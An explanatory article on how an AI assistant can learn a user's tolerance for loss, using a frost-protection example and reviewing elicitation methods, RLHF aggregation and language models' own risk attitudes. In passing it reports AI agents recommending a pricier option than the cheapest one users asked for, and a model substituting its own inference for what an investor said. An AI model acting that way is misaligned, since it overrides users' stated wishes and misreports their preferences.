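| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% |
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% |
| Price lists | 37% | 36% |
| Lottery menu | 35% | Not measured |

The simulated people made choices and mistakes according to the same formulas that DOSE uses, which probably makes DOSE look better than it would with real people. The comparison may also make price lists look better, because Chapman and colleagues found that real answers to them were noisier than the simulated ones. In their survey of 2,000 Americans, many of whom answered again about six months later, DOSE's estimates were more stable than those from price lists. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a later paper on the method, also reports that DOSE was faster.

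The survey's median loss-aversion coefficient was 0.98, and about half the respondents gave losses less weight than gains. Among 439 people in laboratory studies that used DOSE, mostly students, the median was 1.99. An assistant that took its prior from the student data would greatly overestimate most Americans' loss aversion.

For a grower, DOSE has a different weakness because it tries to learn about her in general, not just about what matters to her frost decision. Loss aversion can cancel out of that decision, so questions that measure it may not improve the advice she gets. The gambles also have equally likely results, which makes them simple to compare but doesn't show how she reacts to a 5% chance.

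*VISTA* (2026), a method for fitting language models to a user's values, addresses the first of these problems by choosing the survey questions that are most informative about the particular answers it needs to predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to provide less than a set fraction of the information that the best first question offered. An assistant could use the same approach to predict whether a grower would protect her crop at various chances of frost, without measuring her whole attitude to risk.

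### Language models as interviewers

Earlier methods chose from a fixed set of questions, but a language model can write new ones and understand answers in ordinary sentences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 and 388 people. The model had five minutes to learn which articles a person would like to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept in their view. It then predicted their answers to new cases.

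The model interviewed some participants by asking yes-or-no questions, asking open-ended questions or making up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles, labeled existing examples. GPT-4 made better predictions after an interview than after reading a written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three tasks, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral question. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

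Asking about specific cases can reveal exceptions that people forget when they state a general rule. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Similarly, a grower might say that she never takes chances with her crop, then decline to spend $1,000 to protect it when the chance of frost is 5%.

Li and colleagues let GPT-4 decide what would be informative. *BED-LLM* (2025) adds the Bayesian step of estimating how much each possible question would reveal. It tests this method on 200 simulated users, each a language model given a paragraph describing someone's taste in films. After up to five questions, the interviewer recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them. The recommendations got higher ratings than those from a model that asked whatever questions it chose or from a method that used a simpler measure of uncertainty.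 But a simulated user working from one paragraph is probably more consistent than a real person.

Neither method accounts for what is at stake. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates how likely each user goal or preference is, simulates the possible answers to each question, and calculates how much the answers would improve its final choice on average. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement is greater than a set penalty for the user's effort.

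They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to find out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Which of 100 animals was the answer | 1 point if correct |
| Medical diagnosis | Which of 15 diseases a patient had | 10 points if correct |
| Flight choice | Which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices | How well the flight matched the user's preferences |
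| Online shopping | Which product a user wanted from an incomplete request | Up to 1 point for a close match |

The researchers compared their method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge when it was ready, and continuing until the model's stated confidence passed a hand-tuned threshold. Their method did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. In a combined version of the first two tasks, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. A confidence threshold requires the same confidence for identifying an animal as for diagnosing a disease, although a wrong diagnosis carries ten times the penalty.

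Diagnosis is the only one of these tasks that involves serious uncertainty about something other than the user's wishes, but every correct diagnosis was worth the same 10 points, so the scoring didn't reward the model for learning how much risk a patient would accept. The flight, shopping, film and article tasks are about taste. A dull film wastes an evening, and learning that someone likes westerns doesn't require them to weigh a small chance of a large loss. The prenatal testing study is older and used simulated interviews, but it is closer to the growers' problem because each woman had to weigh risks according to her own values.

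The results of an interview may also depend on which model conducts it. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) used simulations to study how models' preferences for certain kinds of information shape what they ask. One assistant might ask mainly about a grower's finances and another about her equipment, which could lead them to give her different advice.

A language model's main advantage for personal advice is that it can ask about things that aren't on a prepared list. Asking a grower "Is there anything else that would make a frozen crop especially bad for you this year?" might reveal a loan payment that no choice between gambles would. The model can then calculate C/L from her figures, offer her a few choices with her own stakes, and use the Bayesian method to interpret what she chooses, instead of setting the threshold by intuition.

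If her ratio is 17% and her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 7% to 27%, advising at 17% has an expected excess cost of $10 a night. Asking whether she would pay $1,000 at a 17% chance of frost cuts that to $2.50 if she answers correctly. She may find the question hard if her threshold is close to 17%, but a wrong answer would then cost her little.

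## Learning a user's threshold from past decisions

If a grower ran her heaters on some cold nights last winter and left them off on others, the assistant can estimate her threshold from those choices without asking her, provided it has the forecast for each night.

### Fitting a threshold to a log

If the grower were perfectly consistent, her threshold would lie between the highest forecast she ignored and the lowest one she acted on. Real records have exceptions, so a common approach is to assume that her chance of acting rises smoothly with the forecast probability p:

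P(act | p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(p − t)))

Here t is her threshold, the forecast at which she is equally likely to act or not, and k measures her consistency. When the forecast is ten percentage points above t, she acts 73% of the time if k is 10 and 99% of the time if k is 50. DOSE uses the same formula for choices between gambles, with k equal to μL.

Suppose the first grower's log covers eight nights.

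| Forecast | Did she protect? | Fitted chance of protecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 12% |
| 15% | Yes | 18% |
| 22% | No | 31% |
| 28% | No | 45% |
| 32% | No | 55% |
| 38% | Yes | 69% |
| 45% | Yes | 82% |
| 50% | Yes | 88% |

She protected the crop at 15% but not at 32%, which no single threshold can explain. Without the 15% night, any threshold between 32% and 38% would fit perfectly. With it, t = 30% and k = 10 make the whole log most probable. As a check, the fitted chances in the last column add up to four, the number of nights on which she protected the crop.

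Eight decisions are too few to estimate the threshold precisely. A rough 95% range is 14% to 46%, which includes her cost–loss ratio of 17%. With k held at 10, the logged decisions are only about three times as probable with a 30% threshold as with a 17% one. The formula also treats the 15% night as a random error. If she protected because a buyer was coming to inspect the fruit the next morning, her stakes were higher that night, and the assistant should leave that night out of the estimate.

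### Inverse decision theory

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) work out how many of a person's yes/no decisions an observer must see to infer how that person weighs the two possible mistakes. In this problem, called inverse decision theory, the observer also knows how likely each answer was to be right. One of their examples is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

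A decision like this has four possible costs, one for each combination of action and outcome, but they reduce to a single number between 0 and 1. For the frost table, that number is C/L. Finding the person's preferences therefore means finding the probability at which their decisions switch.

Only decisions near a user's threshold help locate it. Nobody would quarantine a traveler whom a perfect test has cleared of a disease, so that decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs freedom against public health. People would disagree about quarantining a traveler with symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh the two. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every decision has an obvious answer, no amount of data can reveal the threshold.

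Halving the allowed error doubles the number of decisions needed, and so does halving how often forecasts fall near the threshold. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to be 95% sure of finding the threshold to within five percentage points. Where frost comes on only 5% of nights, as in the earlier example, the same guarantee takes about 170 nights for a threshold of 17% and about 4,300 for a threshold of 30%, because forecasts that high are rare. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can do much better in general.

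Four correct answers to well-chosen questions would give the same precision. Laidlaw and Russell defend observation on the grounds that people may find it hard to judge choices described in the abstract, so their answers may differ from what they do. That is a good reason to check a stated threshold against the log, but 4,300 nights is too long to wait for an estimate from the log alone.

These figures assume that the person never makes a mistake. Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who uses only a patient's blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best decisions possible with them. The number of decisions needed is about the same if the observer knows which information the doctor uses, but otherwise halving the error takes roughly four times as many decisions. A grower who goes by the temperature on the television news is like this doctor, so an assistant should find out where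 she gets her forecasts before it interprets her decisions.

Random mistakes also slow the learning. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated a person who chose the better option only 60% of the time, and needed about 100 rounds for a preliminary identification of that person's attitude to risk. Mistakes from inexperience are harder to handle because they aren't random. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that under some conditions, but not others, an observer can recover the preferences of a person who is still learning to act well. The choices a new grower makes in her first winter may therefore be a poor guide to what she wants.

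Laidlaw and Russell assume that people minimize average loss, and leave prospect theory to later work. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong, using a robot that must move among people without hitting them. In preliminary experiments with users who gave extra weight to rare collisions, a learner based on prospect theory recovered their preferences much better than one that assumed they cared only about average outcomes.

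### How often to ask an investor

Automated investment managers, or robo-advisers, face the same problem. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) model one that each month either picks a client's portfolio or asks her to pick. Her choice shows how much risk she wanted that month, but choosing takes time. They value an hour of her time at about $30, or 0.08% of an average account of $37,500.

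The simulated client makes mistakes but is right on average, so the adviser averages her choices. Her attitude to risk depends on whether the market is calm, normal or volatile, and the adviser asks her five times in each state before deciding for her. Within two years, the adviser's results were close to those of one that knew her preferences from the start. Asking less often gave better results early on but worse ones later.

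The adviser did better even than a client who chose every portfolio herself at no cost, because averaging removed her mistakes. But as with survey answers, averaging can't remove an error that a person makes every time.

Five requests are far fewer than the theory requires. One of the general guarantees Alsabah and colleagues prove would require nearly 25,000 requests in each market state to be 95% sure of the client's exact position on their scale. But the advice can be good without her exact position, just as a grower loses little when her assistant's threshold is slightly off.

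In that model, the client's attitude in a given market never changes. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) lets it change with her circumstances, so her old answers go out of date. Asking more often keeps her answers current, but recent returns bias them more. She overstates her caution after a bad month and understates it after a good one. Over a longer interval between questions, good and bad months partly cancel out.

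There is a single best interval between contacts, which is longer for clients who react strongly to returns and when markets are volatile, and shorter for clients whose circumstances change often. With one set of values from the paper's examples, including a 5% chance each month that the client's attitude shifts, the approximate formula gives an average error in her estimated risk tolerance of 18% with monthly contact, 12% with contact every four months and 18% with yearly contact. Wealthfront, a large robo-adviser, limited clients to one change of risk score a month and suggested that anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year try another manager.

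Likewise, the assistant should ask a grower about her threshold again if she takes out a loan, because a major change in circumstances is a better reason to ask than a scheduled date. The morning after a neighbour loses his crop is a bad time to ask.

*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) replaces the client's choice with a score. The adviser describes an investment by its possible gains and losses, the client rates how well it suits her, and the adviser adjusts the next suggestion. If her scores are exact and she says whether the suggestion was too bold or too cautious, her answers identify her risk aversion. If her scores contain errors, the probability that she accepts a suggestion still rises toward 1 as the rounds continue. These mathematical results assume that the client's risk aversion follows one particular formula, and nobody has yet shown that real clients can give such scores.

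### Conversations and personal data

A language model can also learn a user's attitude to risk from conversation. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), models interviewed people who had been given one of three investor profiles. The models identified preferences about as accurately as a human expert for two of the profiles, but were 40.5% less accurate for the risk-taking investor. Participants caused some of the failures, but in others the model replaced what the investor had said with something that fitted the rest of the conversation.

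Past behavior offers far more data. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses nearly 1.5 million trades and 141,000 statements of belief to test how well models predict individual people's beliefs and actions. A written summary of a person's profile helped predict their final beliefs, but predicting individual trades depended more on the recent sequence of actions. An assistant should therefore keep the grower's log of forecasts and decisions, not just a note that she is "fairly bold".

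Even a complete history omits some of what an assistant needs to know. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate a user's phone, distinguishes between requirements the assistant can infer from the user's activity and those it can learn only by asking. A grower's bank record might show what she paid for fuel, but not how she felt about staying up all night.

Accurate inferences about a user can also lead to bad advice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that when users asked for the cheapest option, personal agents recommended one that cost $208 more because they had worked out from personal data that the users could afford it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with long-term memory, covers a related failure, where an agent treats past risk-taking as a fixed trait and recommends more risk than the user can now bear. A grower who left her crop unprotected at 25% before she had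 a mortgage may not want to do so now.

### One threshold, several explanations

Suppose a longer log confirms that the first grower protects her crop only when the forecast probability is above 30%, although her cost–loss ratio is 17%. Players with the same stakes in the road-salting game reported similar cutoffs. She may like risk, distrust the forecast, misread probabilities or have costs that the assistant can't see. All four explanations fit the log, so the assistant could predict her decision on another night with the same stakes without knowing which is true.

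The explanations lead to different predictions when the stakes change. Suppose a subsidy cuts the price of a night's heating from $1,000 to $200, which lowers C/L to about 3%.

| Why she waits for 30% | Her own threshold at $200 | Threshold the assistant should use |
|---|---|---|
| A night of heating also costs her $800 worth of sleep | 17% | 17% |
| She thinks forecast probabilities are 1.8 times too high | 6% | 3% if the forecasts are calibrated for her orchard, 6% if she is right |
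| She misreads a 30% chance as 17% | 10% | 3%, with an explanation |
| She likes risk, and a $6,000 loss feels only 3.3 times as bad as a $1,000 one | 10% | 10%, if she stands by it |

If she has no hidden costs and forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, keeping the old 30% threshold would cost her an average of $410 a night, about twice the cost of heating every night.

The last two rows give the same threshold because both growers act when the probability of frost, p, is above (C/L)^0.67. One grower likes risk in this way. The other misreads p as p^1.49 and acts when p^1.49 is above C/L, which is the same condition. The two would make identical decisions on every frost night, whatever protection cost and however much fruit was at stake. The difference still matters, because the assistant should correct a misreading but has a reason to respect a preference.

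Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, describe a similar problem with insurance records. Someone who acts as if a 3% risk were 7% may believe that it is 7%, or may know that it is 3% and give it extra weight. When a single event either happens or doesn't, an observer can't tell which from the person's choices. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) explains that several combinations of beliefs and preferences may predict a woman's insurance choices equally well, but an observer needs the combination that contains her actual beliefs to predict whether she will book a vacation for next summer.

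Differences in skill can also be mistaken for differences in preference. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, argue that researchers usually attribute differences between radiologists' decisions to preferences, when some may come from skill. A grower who can predict frost from the evening sky may ignore a 25% frost forecast because she has good reason to think the night will stay warm.

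### Telling the explanations apart

Records of more than one choice by the same person can sometimes distinguish probability weighting from misjudged risks. Barseghyan and colleagues consider people who buy two insurance policies and choose a deductible for each, which is the part of a loss they pay themselves. In their model of probability weighting, people give extra weight to the worst outcome, so they tend to choose equal deductibles to avoid having a single worst outcome. People who only misjudge the risks don't have this reason to choose equal deductibles. Among 5,000 simulated customers, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 with probability weighting and 0.05 with misjudged risks.

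Another method uses facts that should change a person's predictions but not their preferences. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied New York judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Without further assumptions, some mix of preferences and private information could explain any pattern of decisions, so he assumed that certain characteristics, such as a history of missing court dates, affected only the judges' predictions. On that assumption, at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. For a grower, wind could be used in the same way, since it affects the chance of frost but not the price of fruit. If she protects her crop on calm nights with a 25% risk of frost but not on windy nights with a 40% risk, a liking for risk can't fully explain her choices.

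An assistant can learn a user's threshold much faster by asking her. It could begin with her beliefs: "Out of 100 nights with a 30% forecast, on how many would you expect frost in your orchard?" If she says 30, she neither misreads the forecast nor distrusts it. If she says 17, the assistant should ask why and compare her answer with the temperatures recorded in her orchard. She may be right, in which case the forecast needs correcting. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) follows the same order in studying language models, finding out their beliefs before estimating which losses best explain their decisions.

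Next, the assistant could ask whether she would pay $1,000 to avoid drawing from a bag in which 20 of the 100 balls would cost her $6,000. This question leaves out the forecast and the heaters. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that choices with known odds depend on how a person values the outcomes and not on her beliefs about the world. If she would rather draw, she probably accepts more risk than the cost–loss rule allows. If she would pay, the reason for her 30% threshold lies in the forecast or the heaters. However, Alsabah and colleagues cite evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical choices like this one than in real ones.

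The assistant should ask about hidden costs directly, with a question such as "Apart from the fuel bill, what are the downsides of a night of heating?" It could also check whether her threshold changes on nights when a neighbour offers to tend the heaters. If it falls to 17%, lost sleep probably explains why it was higher before. More than one explanation may be true, so the assistant should keep separate estimates of her beliefs, costs and attitude instead of storing one threshold.

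### When the log contains the assistant's own advice

So far we have assumed that the decisions in the log are the grower's own, but once she starts taking advice, they are partly the assistant's. Suppose her real threshold is 17%, but the assistant has estimated 30% from the eight-night log and advises her accordingly. She follows the advice on 80% of nights and her own judgment on the rest. When the forecast is between 17% and 30%, she therefore protects her crop only a fifth of the time. If the assistant added these nights to its log, it would become more confident in the wrong threshold.

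Following advice is weak evidence of agreement. On a night with a 25% chance of frost, the grower in this example has an 80% chance of leaving the heaters off, and a grower with a threshold of 30% would almost certainly leave them off too. The assistant can therefore barely distinguish the two when the heaters stay off. If she runs the heaters against its advice, that is much stronger evidence that her threshold is below 30%.

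McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe why people might follow advice they disagree with. A recommendation can become a default that people are reluctant to depart from, as when a judge hesitates to release a defendant whom an algorithm has rated high-risk. In their model, an algorithm that sometimes withholds its recommendation can improve the final decisions.

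Advice also limits what users learn about themselves. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models consumers who discover their tastes through experience, while a provider influences what they try. Depending on what they experience, consumers may learn their preferences, keep a mistaken view of them, or stop learning. A grower who has always followed her assistant's advice to protect her crop when the risk reaches 17% has never found out whether she could tolerate leaving it unprotected on a night with a 20% risk.

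The simplest remedy is to ask what she plans to do before showing her the recommendation, and to record that plan separately from what she does. On some nights, with her consent, the assistant could show only the probability. This works best when the probability is near her estimated threshold, because her choices then provide the most information about the threshold and a mistake does little harm.

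## Risk attitudes of language models and how training changes them

An assistant that has been told a grower's threshold for loss can still give her advice that doesn't suit her, because its language model may itself lean toward or away from risk. Some of that leaning probably comes from training on human ratings.

### One reward for three growers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model gives each answer a single score, r, for all raters, and assumes that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability

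1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a third grower, who would lose $2,500 in a frost, joins the first two. Protection costs each of them $1,000, so the first grower's threshold is 17%, the second's 50% and the third's 40%. Each asks whether to protect on a night with a 30% chance of frost, without mentioning money, and compares the answers "protect" and "don't protect". Only the first grower prefers "protect". The reward model fits these ratings best if it gives "protect" a one-in-three chance of being preferred, so it scores "protect" ln 2, or about 0.69, below "don't protect". A language model that only maximizes this reward will then give all three growers the answer "don't protect".

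Each grower has one vote, however much is at stake, so the other two outvote the first whenever the probability is between 17% and 40%. The model therefore ends up with a 40% threshold. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this threshold costs the first grower an extra $163 a night and the second an extra $10. A 29% threshold would cut their combined excess cost from $173 to $105.

With more than two possible answers, preference training can go against the majority's first choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning combines differing raters by a voting rule called Borda count, which in effect scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first,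 then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven comparisons and blue wins six, so training favours red even though most people prefer blue. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that such pooling can smooth away rare but important preferences, which could easily include those of an orchardist with a 3% threshold.

The growers' problem arises because they left out information that Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. If each had stated the possible loss, the reward model could have learned to score "protect" higher for a $6,000 loss than for a $2,000 one. Attitude to risk is harder to include because people seldom state it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range would suggest that raters disagree, so an assistant could ask the user a question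 before advising.

Another remedy is a personalized reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a separate reward for each user from that user's earlier choices between answers. But personalized answers are hard to judge. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge them correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, and trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

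It is hard to find evidence that personalized reward models work for decisions with uncertain outcomes. Ratings are also less reliable for these decisions because users may judge advice by its outcome. For example, a grower who rates advice the next morning may mark down a sensible recommendation to protect crops from frost because no frost came.

### Default attitudes

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses for its clients. Two questions cover how long the person will invest, and five cover risk tolerance. The prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor", and each model answered the whole questionnaire 100 times in separate conversations. The researchers then changed the opening line to describe a particular kind of person. The table shows average risk scores, where a higher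 score means more risk tolerance.

| Description in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
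| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

By default, GPT scored as moderately aggressive and gave the most varied answers. Gemini scored as moderate and was very consistent. Llama was the most conservative but still scored as moderate, with an average only 0.3 points below Gemini's.

Gemini and Llama scored lower when the prompt described a person with below-average wealth than when it described a risk-averse one. Low wealth is a good reason to assume low capacity for loss, but it is much weaker evidence of unwillingness to take risks. An assistant that confused the two could treat a poor user who is willing to take risks as risk-averse. The effect of experience is partly built into the questionnaire, since two of the five risk questions are about investment knowledge and past investments.

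Even the default prompt gives the model a role to play, so these scores may show what kind of investor the model pictures rather than what it would advise. Fish and colleagues compared scores with advice more directly. They gave 54 models the 30-question survey of risky activities and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently. A model recommended the riskier option in people's dilemmas about 5 percentage points more often for each extra point in its own score, and 3 percentage points more often for each extra point in the user's score. Only the model's effect was statistically significant, but both estimates are uncertain by more than 4 percentage points either way, so the study doesn't show that the model's attitude matters more than the user's.

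Choices between lotteries didn't predict the models' advice. With prizes of $10, many models treated the question as a maths problem and picked the option with the higher average. Their choices differed when the stakes were at least $1,000, but the differences didn't match the survey. Claude Opus 5 said it was fairly likely to go whitewater rafting at high water, yet preferred a certain $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. To find out how cautious an assistant's frost advice is, a developer should therefore test that advice directly.

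In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their average return, μ, and standard deviation, σ, both in percent. They scored each investment as

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

and estimated β, the model's risk aversion. Every model was risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Consider a safe investment that returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The formula favours the risky investment if β is below about 0.0049, so the least cautious model would choose it and the most cautious would not.

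Irrelevant details also affected how strongly the models preferred one option to another. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of them. This matters most when the options are close, as they are for a grower on a night near her threshold.

Risk attitudes also seem to vary less among models than among people. Fish and colleagues found models slightly more risk averse than people and less varied, and *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* found a narrower range among six models than among 100 people. In a foraging game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Llama 3.3 was more cautious than the human players, and its choices varied less. A user with an unusual tolerance for loss may therefore try several models without finding a suitable one.

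### Fitting a utility function to a model

Wang, Li and Chen (2025) studied six small open models with seven or eight billion parameters in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They first gave the models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, and all six scored close to average under neutral instructions. The researchers then generated thousands of choices between two lotteries to measure the models' risk attitudes more precisely.

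Suppose one lottery pays $100 or $900 with equal probability, and another pays $300 or $500 with equal probability. The first pays $500 on average and the second $400, so a risk-neutral model takes the first. A model with logarithmic utility values the first as much as a certain $300 and the second as much as a certain $387, so it takes the second. Many such choices show how quickly each extra dollar loses value for the model.

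Wang and colleagues assumed, as in DOSE, that a model picks the lottery with the higher average utility more often when the difference in average utility is bigger. They tried several families of utility function, estimated the parameters of each with Bayes' rule, and checked how well each fitted function predicted choices they had held back. Guessing would predict about half of those choices correctly.

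| Model | Kind of training | Choices predicted by the best function |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Base | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Base | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math | Specialized for maths | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Reasoning | 60% |

A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models were clearly the most predictable. Wang and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models less predictable, but their evidence for this is weak. They seem to be referring to the maths and reasoning models, which differ from the others in more ways than the use of human ratings. But they also describe Qwen 2.5 Instruct, one of the two most predictable models, as trained to align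 with human preferences.

The choice of utility function also needs caution. For Llama 3.1 Instruct, Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for decisions over time, predicted 94% of choices, while no other function predicted more than about 56%. For a single lottery, Epstein–Zin ranks options in the same order as constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a simpler family that includes logarithmic utility and was also tested. CRRA should therefore have been able to predict the same choices, so the gap probably comes from the fitting procedure. Some of the other language models may also be more coherent than their scores suggest.

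### Setting a chosen risk level

The easiest way to change a model's risk attitude is to describe one in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 Instruct to act as a cautious investor, its score on the 13-question test fell from 26 to 15. When they told it to act as an aggressive one, the score rose to 42. The base models' scores changed less. Prompts like these make a model's advice more or less cautious, but the word "cautious" doesn't specify whether the threshold should be 11.5% or 4.5%.

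The researchers tested whether examples could convey a risk attitude more precisely. They used a target utility function to choose between lotteries, then put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt for the model to imitate. Adding more examples didn't bring the model closer to the target. This is discouraging for anyone building an assistant to learn a grower's risk attitude from her log, though larger models may do better.

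Further training worked best. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the option that the target function chose. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to make that option more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 Instruct's choices on new lotteries matched the target's after training. The last column is below 100% because the target's choices are partly random.

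| Target attitude | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 83% | 92% | 94% |
| Slightly less risk averse | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| Strongly risk seeking | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Prospect theory | 85% | 93% | 95% |

DPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons across six models and six targets. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small Llama model toward two values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new investments, its choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456.

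The new attitude carried over only partly to other situations. After Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to seek risk, its answers about financial risks changed much more than its answers about health, recreation or ethics. On the 13-question test, Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 29 after training to seek risk and 25 after training on logarithmic utility, a far smaller difference than prompts produced. The lotteries also offered only prizes, so they may not predict how the model would treat a $6,000 loss.

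Training also needs far more choices than a user could provide. The researchers generated 10,000 questions for each of their two datasets, so the answers had to come from a formula. To train a model for one user, a developer would first have to measure that user's attitude to risk and fit a utility function to it. The developer could then use that function to calculate the recommendation without training the model.

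*InvestAlign* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained each model on a range of risk attitudes instead of training a separate model for each attitude. The training data came from the mathematical solution to an investment problem in which a person chooses how much to put into a stock while being drawn toward an adviser's choices. The data covered ten levels of risk aversion and ten levels of the adviser's influence, with ten examples of each combination. Each prompt described both levels in ordinary language, so the model could learn how the right investment changes with the investor.

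The researchers compared the models' investments with those of 119 people, mostly finance professionals and students. Training reduced the average squared error by 46% to 61%, with similar reductions on two harder problems that weren't in the training data. But the researchers aimed to reproduce investors' behavior, including their tendency to copy others, which a good adviser might warn a client against.

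### A trained attitude or an explicit rule

A developer could train the growers' assistant to match each grower's attitude to risk, or describe that attitude in the prompt, and have the model recommend an action directly. Alternatively, the model could collect the costs and the forecast, and a short program could compare the forecast probability with the grower's threshold.

The main advantage of the first design is that it can handle problems without numbers. One person in the study by Fish and colleagues was considering paying to retrain for a new career, which might waste time and money and would also affect their wife. Nobody can supply a reliable C, L or p for that decision, and forcing it into a formula could hide what matters most. A model can discuss the marriage, the savings and the chance of returning to the old job together.

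An explicit rule lets the user find the mistake when the advice is wrong. If the assistant shows a 30% chance of frost, a $1,000 cost of protection and a $2,000 loss, the first grower can see that the loss figure is wrong. She can't tell whether the error lies in the loss figure, the forecast or the model's own risk attitude if a trained model outputs only "don't protect". An explicit rule is also easy to update when her circumstances change.

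Even with a rule, the model still influences the advice if it supplies the probability. A cautious model might estimate 25% when the evidence supports 15%, and the program would then recommend that the first grower protect the crop. But the assistant can store the model's probabilities and compare them with the actual weather, and for frost it can use a forecasting service's probability instead.

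It matters whether models' stated probabilities are consistent with their decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that in medical diagnosis, these probabilities often failed to capture everything that influenced a model's decision, though the failures were small for the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and their decisions were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success.

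A compromise is to put the rule in the prompt and let the model apply it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with kidney disease screening, a game about finding a hidden enemy, and predictions of social science experiments. They expressed the same rule in different ways, such as acting when the chance of an event is above 33%, or treating a missed event as twice as bad as a false alarm. The most capable models behaved consistently across these versions, but weaker models often didn't.

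*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* reports less encouraging results. It estimated how four models weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms, then tested whether they could follow instructions to use different weights. All the models struggled to adopt the new weights or to describe the ones they had been using. Newer models may do better, but comparing two numbers takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave that step to a model.

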